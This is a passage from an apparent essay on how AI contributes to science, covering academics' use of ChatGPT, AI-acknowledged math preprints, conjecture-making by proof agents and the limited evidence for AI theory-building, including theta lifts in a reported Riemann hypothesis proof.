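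*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academics. When exploring a new direction, the academics often asked the model what to investigate. When working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked the model to improve or assess it. These requests don't show how good the model's suggestions were.

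Mathematicians are also using AI more in their papers. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had risen from 4% in April 2026. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, such as a proof, an example or an idea.

### Making conjectures

Proof agents make small conjectures all the time, because every lemma starts as a guess that something is true and useful. Claude's suggestion of √X theta lifts in the Riemann proof was a very good guess of this kind. But agents make these guesses to reach a goal that someone else has set. A conjecture worth publishing for its own sake should be plausible, hard to settle and revealing if true. A computer can test plausibility on examples, but it has no quick way to test whether a conjecture is hard to settle or would be revealing.

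The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. This imbalance may be spreading. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists and found that about 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI's mathematical conjectures are both true and interesting.

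### Building theories

The evidence is weakest for theory-building. According to Chandra and colleagues, agents working alone had not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. In mathematics, most of the AI proofs that experts have studied combine known methods.

This is less damning than it sounds, since few mathematicians build a theory either. A new theory also takes years to recognise, because the test is whether other people adopt its definitions and use them to prove things. The most likely exception so far is the use of theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians have had that proof for only two weeks, and a person helped find it.
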